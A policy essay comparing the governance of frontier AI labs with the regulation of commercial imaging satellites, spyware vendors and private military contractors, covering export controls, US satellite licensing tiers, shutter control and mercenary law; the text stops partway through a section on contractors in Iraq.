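# Governing frontier AI labs: lessons from private satellite firms, spyware vendors and military contractors

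## What satellite firms, spyware vendors, military contractors and AI labs sell

For most of the twentieth century, a handful of governments largely kept to themselves the ability to photograph other countries from orbit, break into foreign communications and send trained soldiers abroad. Private companies have sold all of these since the early 1990s. Frontier artificial intelligence (AI) labs, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have joined them more recently. In each industry, companies have something that a state wants for itself but does not want a rival to have. Governments have therefore tried to control sales while keeping their own supply.

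Private power over war is much older than that. Kris (2026), in *Non-State Entities and National Security*, cites the British East India Company and the privateers of the American Revolution. Since the late twentieth century, according to Kris, companies have come to lead governments in much of the technology, data and talent that armies and intelligence agencies rely on, and some now limit how states may use them. In March 2026 the US Defense Department designated the AI lab Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security, after the company barred the use of its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, found it ironic that a government that had declined to regulate the leading labs now depended on one with which it was openly at odds.

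Kris worries about either side prevailing in such disputes. Company directors do not answer to voters, so a firm that withholds a military capability overrides officials who do. But a government that forces these firms to comply also gains power over private life, because the same firms serve civilians.

### Four businesses

Satellite imaging firms sell pictures of the ground and, increasingly, software that detects changes in them. Planet Labs operates more than a hundred satellites and continually updates its images of the Earth's entire landmass. Customers pay by subscription or by use, and download the images through a website or an API, which lets other programs request the data. Planet Labs' *Quarterly Report (Form 10-Q)* (2026) reports that defence and intelligence customers supplied $61.4 million of its $94.2 million in revenue in the three months to the end of April 2026, while civil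 agencies and commercial buyers supplied a little over $16 million each. This is typical of the industry, according to Altagrove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026). Planet Labs also has civilian customers. Alongside the Swedish armed forces and NATO, Ex Terra's *Gains and Losses Reported by Planet in 2025 Year-End Results* lists a German mapping agency that shares its access with more than 400 institutions, and a Californian utility that uses the images in its wildfire models.

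Commercial spyware is software that secretly takes data from phones and computers, and companies sell it mostly to governments. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli firm NSO Group. It can copy a phone's files, photos and browsing history and turn on its microphone and camera (Esquivel Golcher, Jaccard and Blau, 2026, *Co-Founder of Controversial Spyware Firm Had Israeli Diplomatic Passport*). The customer is usually a police force or an intelligence agency. The vendor sets up the system, and the agency's staff use it to target people's phones. *The Key Challenges of Governing Commercial Spyware* (Korzak, 2026) cites a 2023 British intelligence assessment that over 80 countries had bought spyware in the preceding decade. Nobody outside the industry knows its annual revenue.

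Private military contractors sell armed protection, training, logistics or combat. They send people, often former soldiers, to wherever the client needs them. Governments hire them to guard diplomats, train armies and supply bases, and mining companies, shipping lines and aid organisations hire them too. Sometimes one government pays for work that benefits another. The best-known contractor is Blackwater, the American firm that guarded US diplomats in Iraq. Kris uses it to illustrate the one thing that newer defence technology companies do not offer, which is personnel on the ground.

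AI labs mainly sell access to hosted models. Customers use a model over the internet while its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, stay on computers that the lab controls. People type requests into an app, and businesses connect their own software through an API. Many people pay nothing, others pay a monthly fee, and businesses mostly pay by the amount of text the model processes. A handful of labs serve millions of businesses in this way, according to *Replacement Through Knowledge Acquisition* (Dinneen and Vagle, 2026). Some developers instead publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run the models without the developer's knowledge.

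### The tools of control

All four products are dual-use, meaning they serve both civilian purposes and military or harmful ones. Lawyers and diplomats have long used the term for goods such as machine tools and chemicals. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at the AI lab OpenAI, adds a finer measure from the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe called "distinguishability", which is how easily an outsider can tell a civilian use of a technology from a military one. A guard with a rifle is fairly easy to classify, but a satellite picture of a port is much harder because a shipping insurer and a naval planner may want the same one.

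Governments, companies and victims have seven main tools for controlling such products:

- An operating licence is permission to run the business at all, usually with conditions. An American firm needs one from the Commerce Department before it operates an imaging satellite.
- An export control requires government permission before goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or persons. In 2013, as Korzak recounts, the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates such controls, extended them to spyware. The US Commerce Department briefly turned the same tool on two Anthropic models in June 2026.
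- A blacklist names organisations with which others may not deal freely. The US Entity List, which has included NSO Group since 2021, names foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that officials usually refuse.
- A purchasing rule fixes what public agencies may buy and on what terms. The Defense Department and the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, have adopted policies that require suppliers to permit "any lawful use" of their products, Kris reports.
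- A contract term binds the two parties to one sale, and it can restrain the state as well as the seller. Anthropic's two prohibitions were of this kind.
- A code of conduct is a set of promises without legal penalties. States in the Pall Mall Process, which France and Britain started, agreed one on hacking tools in April 2025.
- A lawsuit lets an injured party seek damages or a court order. The messaging service WhatsApp sued NSO Group and in 2025 won almost $170 million in punitive damages, a sum since cut to $4 million.

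### Five questions

Whether a governance tool can work depends more on the market it regulates than on how strict the tool is. Five questions identify the market features that matter.

1. Can the government identify the sellers? A licence reaches only firms that apply for one, and a blacklist only names that officials know. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, has tried to map the spyware market. The Record's *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024* gives its count: 561 vendors, suppliers, investors, individuals and other entities in 46 countries. Even so, the Atlantic Council calls the resellers and brokers in that market a "critical information gap". The gap matters because these middlemen have arranged sales that regional export controls would otherwise have prevented, as Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation*,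 reports.

2. Can the government see what customers do with the product after the sale? A ban on spying on journalists means little if nobody can check. A former Moroccan intelligence officer's testimony, in OCCRP's *Moroccan Government Used Powerful Israeli Pegasus Spyware, Former Intelligence Officer Says*, has reopened the question of whether NSO Group sees what its clients collect. A lab that hosts its model is better placed, because every request passes through its computers, although the government sees those requests only if the lab shares them.

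3. Can the government stop supply to one customer without stopping it for all? If it cannot, enforcement also punishes allies, civilians and its own agencies, and officials will hesitate to use it. Online delivery makes selective refusal easier. When Planet restricted its images of the Middle East in the spring of 2026, its chief executive told investors that core customers still had immediate access and that the delay concerned publication, according to Altagrove.

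4. Do equivalent suppliers exist out of reach? Export officials call this foreign availability. Where it is high, a control costs domestic firms their sales and denies the buyer nothing. The equivalent supplier may even be the same company at a new address, a practice that researchers call jurisdiction hopping.

5. Does the regulator itself depend on the product? A state that buys a great deal can impose terms as a customer. It will also be slow to punish a supplier that it cannot replace, and, as Korzak stresses for spyware, it may prefer loose rules because it uses the product too.

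Which controls work depends partly on what a company sells. Suppose one company makes a box that opens any electronic lock. It sells the box to locksmiths and the police, and the government wants to keep it from a hostile neighbouring country. If there is one factory and no rival maker, an operating licence and an export control will probably be enough, because customs officers can look for a physical box and the neighbour has no other supplier. Neither tool would stop a locksmith from using the box for burglary, because nobody sees how it is used.

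If the company instead keeps the machine at its headquarters and reads out codes by telephone, it hears every request and can cut off a single caller, so contract terms and customer checks become useful. The neighbour's obvious way around them is to call through a respectable-looking firm in a third country. If a factory abroad starts making an equally good machine, the export control mostly moves the sale there, and the government needs other governments to join it in a shared control list or at least a code of conduct. If the government's own police can no longer work without the machine, its threat to blacklist the maker stops being credible. If someone posts the blueprint online, a lawsuit may ruin that person, but no tool on the list can undo the release.

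### Where AI labs differ

AI labs are most like a company that sells remote access to a system it runs, and a leak of their model weights is a constant worry. They also differ from satellite firms, spyware vendors and military contractors in ways that affect nearly every governance tool.

A general-purpose model has no separate military version that a control list could name. Hickey's examples are a medical diagnosis model that could assist with battlefield triage and a customer-support model that could sort intelligence reports. Both are easy to convert, so Hickey expects rivals to have trouble judging each other's intentions. A rule can define spyware by its purpose, which is breaking into phones, but a similar rule for general-purpose models would miss most of what matters. Officials have to define the dangerous product by what the model can do, who is asking, or what they ask for.

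NSO Group's customers could in principle be listed on one page, while the largest AI services have hundreds of millions of users, nearly all of them civilians. AI providers therefore can't check each user by hand, and an order that shuts off a model affects schools and hospitals as well as the intended target.

Weights can also be copied at almost no cost. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex plants, with AI models, which spread cheaply once their weights are out. Spyware is software too, and it also leaks, but it depends on flaws in other people's products, and those flaws get patched. Apple issued an emergency update in 2016 after a suspicious text message reached the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a dissident in the United Arab Emirates. A stolen model doesn't depend on such flaws and keeps working, although newer models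 may overtake it.

Planet earns about two-thirds of its revenue from defence and intelligence customers, and spyware vendors sell mainly to governments. Kris observes that traditional arms makers have strong reasons to stay aligned with the state that buys from them, while technology companies with civilian and foreign customers can more easily refuse it. The leading AI labs earn most of their revenue from businesses and consumers, so a purchasing rule gives a government less influence over them than over an imaging firm. Such a rule still has some use, because a government can hurt a company in ways other than not buying from it.

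### Reasoning from older technologies

People disagree about whether lessons from older dual-use technologies apply to AI at all. Vermeer (2024), of the American research organisation RAND, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*. Vermeer considered how dangerous each technology was, whether it had both civilian and military uses, how hard it was to enter the field, and whether it involved physical things that a government could control. The comparison suggested different models for governing different kinds of AI. Systems that are dangerous, expensive and tied to trackable hardware might suit international controls like those on nuclear material. Low-risk systems might suit the looser arrangements used for the internet. Systems that are dangerous but easy to obtain resemble genetic engineering,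 where scientists voluntarily paused some experiments in the 1970s until they had agreed on safety rules.

The US government used export controls to try to stop strong encryption from spreading, but the knowledge spread anyway, and constitutional protection of free speech made the controls legally doubtful. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any scheme that relies heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. This is a serious objection to export controls on published models. It is a weaker objection to controls on hosted models, because a lab that sells answers doesn't distribute the weights, and the main risk is that someone steals them.

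Much of the wider debate compares AI with nuclear weapons. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* supports the comparison on the basis of the two technologies' consequences rather than their physics. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons as the strongest precedents for AI because they combine legal duties with inspections. Critics answer that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is a general-purpose technology that is hard to detect, mostly in private hands and fast-moving, with no agreement on its dangers.

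Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history. Hatz accepts most of these differences but argues that an analogy can be useful without a close match, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, widens the range of proposals people discuss, and shows what is likely to fail. For instance, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put atomic energy under international control, because it saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. One scholar in Hatz's review expects AI proposals with the same flaw to be rejected too.

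This argument is persuasive, but it defends analogy only as a source of ideas and warnings, not of institutions to copy. Hatz's selection also somewhat favours the analogy, since the review included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case and excluded those that discussed the comparison without engaging closely with nuclear history or theory.

More recent work has moved away from comparisons with bombs. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds better parallels for monitoring models in use, though none is exact: the monitoring of bank transactions, the tracking of side effects after a drug goes on sale, and accident reporting in aviation. Banking provides evidence that checking who is behind each transaction is feasible at scale, provided that transactions go through a well-defined intermediary, as they do when a lab hosts its model.

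One of the critics' complaints does not apply to satellite firms, spyware vendors and military contractors. Governments built the first atomic bombs themselves, whereas these three industries consist of private sellers with the state among their customers. The complaint about general-purpose use still applies, and even a close parallel can mislead. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) makes the most direct case for learning from spyware. It compares QuaDream, an Israeli spyware vendor that set up a subsidiary outside Israel to reach the European market despite export controls, with the Chinese firms Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, whose subsidiaries in Singapore bought services from OpenAI and Google. Both cases involve a subsidiary in a convenient country, and the article treats them as the same problem. But QuaDream was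 a seller avoiding its regulator, while the Chinese firms were buyers getting around country-based controls. Tighter checks on customers might catch the buyers but would do little about a seller that has already moved out of its regulator's reach.

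## 1992–2020: the US licence for private imaging satellites

The United States created a licence for private imaging satellites before any such satellite existed. The *Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992* lets the Secretary of Commerce license companies to photograph the Earth from orbit (remote sensing). The secretary delegated this task to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the Commerce Department agency that also runs the country's weather satellites. The United States had to require some kind of permission because the Outer Space Treaty obliges governments to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space.

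Congress and the president both wanted the industry to grow. In the Act's findings, Congress described developing a market for satellite images as a job exclusively for the private sector. Bush (1992), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, listed faster licensing and fewer restrictions on privately gathered data among the Act's aims.

### Why the government allowed sharp images

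The Act left open how sharp the images could be and which foreigners could buy them. Officials argued over both questions for more than a year while applications piled up. In March 1994 President Bill Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 23, which opened the market with conditions. Samuel Berger, Clinton's deputy national security adviser, explained the reasons for the policy in a memo included in the White House's declassified file, *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994).

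Until then, Berger explained, the government had refused to export imaging satellites and had not encouraged companies to sell high-quality pictures. But farmers, city planners, mining companies and news organisations now wanted such pictures. Russia, France, China, Japan and the European Space Agency already had space industries, and Israel, India, South Africa, Canada and South Korea were developing them. As the technology spread, withholding it protected fewer secrets. The Commerce Department expected a market of $5 billion to $15 billion by the turn of the century, and Berger hoped this market would bring defence companies new work.

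The directive was more permissive about selling images than about exporting the technology to take them. It told officials to restrict exports of sensitive components, because the government did not want to help other countries build independent systems. Selling images carried less risk than selling satellites, because a foreign ministry that bought images from an American company depended on a supplier that the US government could inspect and interrupt. The directive also told officials to look favourably on any satellite whose images would be no better than those on sale, or planned for sale, somewhere in the world. Twenty-six years later, Commerce based a regulation on this comparison.

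### From application to licence

A 2017 memorandum between the departments set out the review procedure in detail, and NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) reprints it. A company that wanted a licence in those years went through five stages:

1. The company sent NOAA a description of the satellite, its sensors, its ground stations and its owners. NOAA put the work at 40 hours, plus 23 hours for a plan to protect the data.
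2. Within three working days, Commerce sent copies to the Departments of Defense, State and the Interior, the Director of National Intelligence and the Joint Chiefs of Staff.
3. Each of these had ten working days to ask for more information, or for up to ten more working days.
4. Once the file was complete, the reviewers had 30 days to make their recommendations, though they could again ask for more time. If Defense or State wanted a condition, it had to explain in writing which national interest was at risk and why.
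5. Commerce had to decide within 120 days of receiving the application. If it missed that date, it had to tell the company what was holding up the decision.

When the departments disagreed, the case went through three committees of increasing seniority, then to the cabinet secretaries and finally to the president. Commerce chaired all three committees, but its draft licence had to include any conditions that Defense or State had determined. If Commerce thought a condition excessive, it had to appeal to the next level.

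In practice, this settled a question the 1994 directive had deliberately left open. According to Berger's memo, the agencies disagreed about whether Commerce could grant a licence at its own discretion once Defense or State had determined the necessary conditions. The Act could be read either way.

The directive set some of the licence conditions. A licensee had to keep a year's record of everything it had told the satellite to photograph and show it to the government on request. It had to use approved encryption, send its data down in a format the government could read, and seek permission before changing the satellite's characteristics. It also had to notify the government of any major agreement with a new foreign customer.

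Reviewers later added limits on radar, night-time imaging, infrared sensors and photographing other satellites. They also limited resolution, the size of the smallest detail an image shows. They worked out these conditions privately, so an applicant could learn what its satellite would be allowed to do only after designing it and waiting for the licence.

### Shutter control and the limit on Israel

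Shutter control is the government's power to order a licensed firm to temporarily stop collecting or selling images of an area. Under the 1994 directive, the Secretary of Commerce decided whether to use it after consulting the Defense or State Department. State and then Defense had objected to an early draft, and the final text added a right of appeal to the president.

By 2017 only the Secretary of Defense, for national security, or the Secretary of State, for foreign policy, could decide to restrict imaging, and neither could delegate the decision. An order was to cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary, and officials had to consider milder measures first, such as delaying the images or reducing their quality. Commerce had to pass the order on to the companies immediately and could object only after the order took effect.

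Congress limited images of Israel through the Kyl–Bingaman amendment, part of the defence authorisation law for 1997, which bars American licensees from releasing images of the country sharper than those available from commercial sources. Commerce sets the exact limit by public notice. When the 2020 rule appeared, the limit was 2 metres, although American companies had been selling one-metre satellite images of other places for two decades. Because the limit depends on what other companies sell, Commerce can loosen it as their images get sharper. Free images from public satellites do not count, because the amendment refers only to commercial sources.

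### Buying the images of Afghanistan

The best-known test of shutter control came in October 2001, when the United States began bombing Afghanistan. The American company Space Imaging owned Ikonos, the first commercial high-resolution satellite. It had accepted shutter control when it launched Ikonos in 1999, so the government could have used that power. Instead, the Pentagon's mapping agency, the National Imagery and Mapping Agency (NIMA), bought exclusive rights to the pictures.

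According to SIGNAL, a magazine on military communications, the contract was worth more than $1.9 million and barred Space Imaging from selling or sharing images of the region with anyone else. NIMA also paid $20 per square kilometre of imagery. At that rate, covering Afghanistan once would have cost about $13 million.

The contract took effect on 7 October and was renewable monthly. UPI (2001) reported that in November NIMA extended it by 30 days, which kept the pictures from the public until at least 5 January 2002. UPI called the arrangement "checkbook shutter control".

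The Pentagon's spokeswoman told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press that sole access would help the campaign succeed. The military also used the pictures to assess bomb damage. Space Imaging described the deal as a "sound business transaction — nothing more, nothing less". The company was struggling, and an order to stop selling would have driven away customers without bringing in any money.

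News organisations that relied on Space Imaging's cheap pictures were frustrated, but they had prepared to fight an order, and the Pentagon had not issued one. Nieman Reports' *Coverage of Terrorism* explains that critics regarded shutter control as prior restraint. The Supreme Court has held this kind of censorship before publication unconstitutional in almost every circumstance. The Radio-Television News Directors Association had promised to sue the first time the government used the power. By buying the images, the Pentagon avoided a lawsuit it might have lost.

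Buying was the better choice for the Pentagon and the company. It was quick and fairly cheap, and it compensated the company. The public was worse off, because a buyer does not have to give reasons, whereas an order would have required the Secretary of Defense to declare that the pictures endangered national security, and a judge could have examined that claim.

Buying up the supply is also practical only while few firms sell the product. In 2001 France helped by forbidding the French company Spot Image to sell pictures of Afghanistan. FlightGlobal reported that the French government had become the only customer for those images, which had a much coarser resolution of 10 metres. If companies in a dozen countries had been selling sharp pictures, the Pentagon would have had to pay all of them, and some might have refused.

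The government soon became a regular customer. In January 2003 NIMA agreed to spend at least $120 million on Ikonos images over three years, under a contract that could reach $500 million over five, according to SpaceNews. That April, the White House's *U.S. Commercial Remote Sensing Policy* (2003) replaced the 1994 directive and covered both licensing and the government's own use of commercial images. The government now needed American imaging firms to stay in business while also deciding what they could sell.

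### Foreign competition

Licence conditions could keep a picture off the market only while American companies were the only ones able to take it. NOAA judges that this was largely true for the first decade or so. By 2006 NOAA had issued about 25 licences, and roughly 29 foreign systems existed. By 2020, 73 American licences were in force. NOAA estimated that more than 250 further foreign systems had begun operating since 2006 or were planned, and more than 40 other countries had imaging satellites.

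The licence limits did the most obvious damage to American radar firms. Radar satellites can take pictures at night and through cloud, so armies value them. American licences capped radar images at a resolution of 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors were selling images at 0.24 metres. Anyone who wanted sharper images could buy them abroad, so the cap lost American firms sales and kept little secret. NOAA pointed out that relaxing each limit only after a foreign rival had passed it would leave American firms "no better than tied for first place".

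Reviewers could ask for more time than the 120-day limit allowed, and NOAA acknowledged that applications for new kinds of sensor had regularly met long delays. It also estimated that the various filings took 110 hours of paperwork.

NOAA added that some operators had set up their businesses overseas, "arguably" because American rules were too strict. NOAA was right to hedge. It gave these figures while explaining why it was about to deregulate, and its count of foreign systems includes some that were only planned. Many foreign governments also had their own reasons to build satellites, as Berger had noticed in 1994, when there was no American commercial industry for the licence to hold back. The radar figures are better evidence than the total number of foreign systems because they compare what customers could buy.

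Commerce first tried to repair the system in 2019, when it proposed dividing satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups by technical criteria and published the conditions for each. Most of the 27 public comments were hostile. Companies complained that almost every commercial satellite would count as high-risk, and some warned that the rule could set the industry back by decades.

### The three tiers of 2020

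In May 2020 Commerce issued a rule that sorted satellites into three tiers by whether a customer could already get the same images elsewhere. Officials had previously asked how dangerous a satellite's images might be.

| Tier | Who already offers equivalent images | Shutter control | Extra temporary conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least one supplier without a US licence | No | No |
| 2 | Only US licensees | Yes | No |
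| 3 | Nobody | Yes | Possible, normally for three years at most |

Images count as equivalent if they can substitute for each other in the market. Officials compare sharpness, the range of light or radio waves that the sensor records, how often the satellite returns to the same place, and restrictions that foreign governments impose. They judge the satellite by the best images it could take, even if the company promises to sell only coarser ones.

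Officials have seven days to check that an application is complete, seven more to choose a tier, and 60 days from the completeness notice to grant or refuse the licence. They must presume that the applicant will obey the law unless they have specific, credible evidence to the contrary. They may not refuse a licence because a satellite is too capable or endangers national security.

Suppose an American company wants to launch a radar satellite with a resolution of 15 centimetres, and the best radar images on sale anywhere have a resolution of 24 centimetres. Under the old system, the company might have waited four months or more for a licence and then been barred from selling images sharper than 50 centimetres.

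Under the 2020 rule, Commerce first decides whether 24-centimetre images are a reasonable substitute. If not, the satellite goes into Tier 3, and Defense and State have 21 days to propose conditions. Defense might ask the company not to sell its sharpest pictures of certain bases. Commerce checks that the request is as narrow as possible and asks whether the company could meet the concern in another way.

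The condition lasts for up to a year from when the government first gets suitable images to study. The Defense Department is supposed to use that time to learn how to hide or protect what the satellite can reveal. It may ask for two one-year extensions if it can justify them. After that, only the Secretary of Defense or State can ask for more time.

When the condition expires, anyone can buy the company's 15-centimetre images, but only a US licensee sells images that sharp, so the satellite moves to Tier 2. The company must still obey shutter control orders and always be ready to encrypt its data in case one arrives. Some years later, a foreign company starts selling images just as sharp. Commerce moves the American satellite to Tier 1, and the company no longer has to obey shutter control orders, because customers could buy from the foreign supplier anyway.

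If the foreign company then goes bankrupt, the American satellite stays in Tier 1. A satellite can move to a stricter tier only if its owner asks for a licence change that puts it there. This protects investors, who had complained that the government could add conditions later. It also means that one short-lived competitor can permanently end the government's power to order an American firm to stop. The rule makes no exception for a competitor whose own government would cooperate in a crisis, as France did in 2001.

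Under the rule, the government also lost most of its information about customers. The 1994 directive had required companies to report important foreign deals before signing them. Since 2020 licences have not listed who receives the images, so a company can sell to a foreign government through a cloud service without telling Commerce. The company needs approval only if the images go straight to a ground station that its licence does not mention. Commerce can inspect the satellite's control centre at 48 hours' notice, but it does not learn what the buyer does with the images.

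### What has changed since 2020

The rule has barely changed. On 6 August 2026, the government's online copy, *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (eCFR, 2020), still had the same tiers, deadlines and shutter control duties. It also still required firms in Tiers 2 and 3 to get the owner's consent before taking detailed pictures of another satellite, a condition that Commerce had promised to reconsider after about two years.

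The temporary conditions were the part of a licence most likely to change. The blog Viventine reports that the American radar firms Umbra and Capella Space began in Tier 3. If so, any temporary conditions on their first satellites would normally have expired within three years of the government first seeing the images.

The Office of Space Commerce, which issues the licences, reviewed its own results in *Commercial Remote Sensing Regulatory Affairs Briefing to ACES* (2024). It had 75 licensees in 2024, up from 68 in 2020. The number of companies rose from 42 to 54, while the number of academic licensees fell from 26 to 21. The office was issuing fewer new licences than before. It issued 11 in 2024, ten of them within 60 days. But applicants complained that the consultation before the 60 days began was opaque and unpredictable in length, so the 60-day figure understates the wait. The office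 still listed the rule's effects on industry, foreign partners and national security as open questions.

The licence has still done some things well. The government knows who the American sellers are, because a satellite is hard to launch secretly and nearly every operator also needs a radio licence. An American company cannot avoid the licensing requirement by moving its control room abroad, since the law covers US persons wherever they operate. But a foreign company that runs its satellites from abroad needs no American licence.

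The war with Iran in 2026 showed how little the US government now relies on formal shutter control. Imaging firms first restricted pictures of the Middle East on their own. One company denied that any government had required this, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. On 4 April Planet Labs told customers that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone indefinitely because the US government had asked all imagery providers to do so, Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters. The blog KeepTrack (2026) noted that this was a request, not an order, and that Planet Labs applied it to images going back to 9 March.

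Planet Labs resumed its Middle East service by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but the government applied new pressure in November. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) summarised a New York Times report on the campaign. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) gave a different motive, the fear that Iran would use the pictures to target American troops. Both motives are plausible, and the government does not have to state either when it makes a request.

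The tiers may help explain why officials make requests rather than give orders. Commerce cannot order a Tier 1 company to stop, but it can ask any company to do so. A request also avoids the courts, needs no cabinet secretary's signature and has no legal limit on the area or period it covers. Companies have good reason to agree when defence and intelligence agencies are their main customers, as they are for Planet Labs. As a buyer, the government can also cut off other users' access to images it pays for, as it did to Ukraine in 2025.

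A request to American firms, like an order, leaves foreign sources of imagery available. Kelevitch (2026), in *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence*, reports that Washington Post reporters counted at least 228 damaged buildings and items of equipment across 15 American military sites in the Gulf. They located 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against free pictures from Sentinel-2, a European public satellite programme. The US government most wanted to limit Iran's access, but Iran already had the pictures.

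## 1994–2025: licences, prosecutions and codes for private military contractors

Private military contractors are harder to find than satellite operators because a contractor needs little more than a client and a list of former soldiers, and it can dissolve when the job ends. Before governments tried to license this trade, many wanted to outlaw it.

Hired foreigners had fought in wars and coups across Africa since the 1960s, and in December 1989 the UN responded with a treaty. The UN General Assembly's *International Convention against the Recruitment, Use, Financing and Training of Mercenaries* obliges its members to punish anyone who recruits, uses, finances or trains mercenaries, and to prosecute suspects or extradite them. In a war, a person counts as a mercenary only if all five of these conditions hold:

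- special recruitment, at home or abroad, to fight in the conflict;
- private gain as the essential motive, together with a promise of pay "substantially in excess" of what the hiring side gives its own soldiers of similar rank;
- neither citizenship of a country at war nor residence in territory that a warring party controls;
- no membership of a warring party's armed forces;
- no official mission as a soldier of a country outside the war.

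Each condition in the definition of a mercenary excludes a large group. The historian Geoffrey Best said of a nearly identical definition in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that any mercenary who failed to escape it deserved to be shot, along with his lawyer. Most contractors sign up to guard, drive or train rather than to fight. A prosecutor has to prove the motive of the accused, who can claim to have acted out of patriotism. Americans working in Iraq during the occupation were excluded because they were citizens of a country at war there. A government can also exempt its foreign fighters by enlisting them in its own army.

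The convention's definition is looser for coup plotters, because it doesn't compare their pay with soldiers' pay. Even so, few states joined. The treaty took effect only in October 2001, and the UN Treaty Collection's *International Convention against the Recruitment, Use, Financing and Training of Mercenaries* lists 37 parties, none of them a permanent member of the Security Council. Cuba joined in 2007 but called the pay condition pointless and said it would keep using its own definition.

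### American licences for military advice

The United States regulated private military contractors through its arms export rules. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1996) required American companies to get approval before providing a "defence service" to foreigners. Training them to use weapons is such a service, so a company that sends retired officers abroad as trainers may need a licence, as an arms maker does, even if it exports no weapons.

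In 1994 Serb rebels held a large part of Croatia, and a UN arms embargo barred military aid to any of the former Yugoslav republics. According to *How 'Operation Storm' Destabilized the Balkans*, an opinion article on Antiwar.com, Pentagon officials therefore referred Croatia's defence minister to Military Professional Resources Incorporated (MPRI), a Virginia company run by retired US generals. The State Department licensed MPRI to teach Croatian officers about the role of an army in a democracy.

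In August 1995 the Croatian army retook the Krajina region within days, and most of its Serb population fled. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US mercenaries accused of abetting genocide* summarises a later class action in which former residents alleged that MPRI had trained and equipped the Croatian army for the attack and designed the battle plan. MPRI denied going beyond its classroom work, and no public evidence has settled whether it did.

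Officials knew the client, the price and the planned work from the licence, and they could have refused it or added conditions. But the political scientist P. W. Singer complained that the law did not require anyone to check how a company carried out a licensed contract. Officials had to tell Congress only about contracts worth $50 million or more.

In 1998 the State Department refused MPRI a licence to advise Equatorial Guinea, whose government had an appalling human rights record. The company lobbied officials and members of Congress, and by 2000 it had the licence.

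Licensing also lets the government penalise those who break the rules. In *Investigation of Xe Services LLC*, the US State Department charged the renamed Blackwater with violations that included unlicensed defence services, breaches of licence conditions and missing records. Xe settled in 2010 for $42 million. In 2021 prosecutors used the same rules against three former US intelligence and military staff who had helped the United Arab Emirates to hack computers. The Justice Department deferred their prosecution under an agreement described in ArentFox Schiff's *US Individuals Providing Defense Services Abroad Need a State Department License*.

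Licensed work can still cause harm. Vectus Global, a company led by Blackwater's founder, Erik Prince, holds a State Department licence for its work in Haiti, where it helps police fight gangs with explosive drones. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *The New Humanitarian Actors* (2026), written at the request of Amnesty International USA, cites reports that 141 strikes by units Vectus supported killed at least 1,243 people between March 2025 and January 2026, including 17 children and at least 43 adults with no gang ties. The US government allowed the sale knowing who the seller and the client were and what the service was.

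### South Africa's law and the Swiss alternative

South Africa had a stronger reason to restrict the trade, because President Nelson Mandela's government did not want apartheid-era soldiers deciding African wars for pay. Executive Outcomes, a company of veterans from the apartheid-era army, had fought for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone in the mid-1990s. In Sierra Leone it drove rebels back from the capital within weeks, and it was paid about $35 million for 21 months' work.

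South Africa's Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act of 1998 banned fighting for private gain. Anyone who wanted to sell advice, training, logistics or security services to a party in a foreign conflict needed permission from a committee of ministers before making the offer, and again before carrying out the contract. This let the government review deals much earlier than the American licence did. Executive Outcomes closed at the end of 1998.

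Thousands of South Africans took security jobs in Iraq after 2003, mostly without applying for the government authorisation that a 1998 law required. Courts convicted only a handful of people, most of whom pleaded guilty and were fined. Mark Thatcher, the son of the former British prime minister, paid a fine of 3 million rand in 2005 for helping to finance a helicopter that coup plotters meant to use in Equatorial Guinea. Intelligence work had exposed the plot, and Zimbabwean police arrested about 70 men when their plane landed in Harare. Parliament passed a stricter law in 2006, but successive governments have not brought it into force.

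Since 2015 Switzerland has required companies based there to declare security work abroad before starting it, and the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs can then review and forbid it. The department's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of the Federal Act* (2026) records 82 declarations from 21 companies in 2025. Officials opened one review, prohibited nothing and filed two criminal complaints over possible failures to declare. The department learns about firms that comply from their declarations, but has to find the others by inspection.

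### Iraq and Nisour Square

The occupation of Iraq turned a modest industry into a very large one. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in August 2008 that at least 190,000 contractors were working in and around Iraq on US-funded contracts, about one for every American soldier there. Most cooked, drove, built or translated. Between 25,000 and 30,000 of them worked for private security companies.

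Order 17 of the Coalition Provisional Authority gave contractors in Iraq immunity from Iraqi legal process for acts under their contracts, unless their home government waived it. Paul Bremer, the American who ran the Authority, signed the final version on 27 June 2004, the day before he handed power to an Iraqi government. The order stayed in force for more than four years after the handover.

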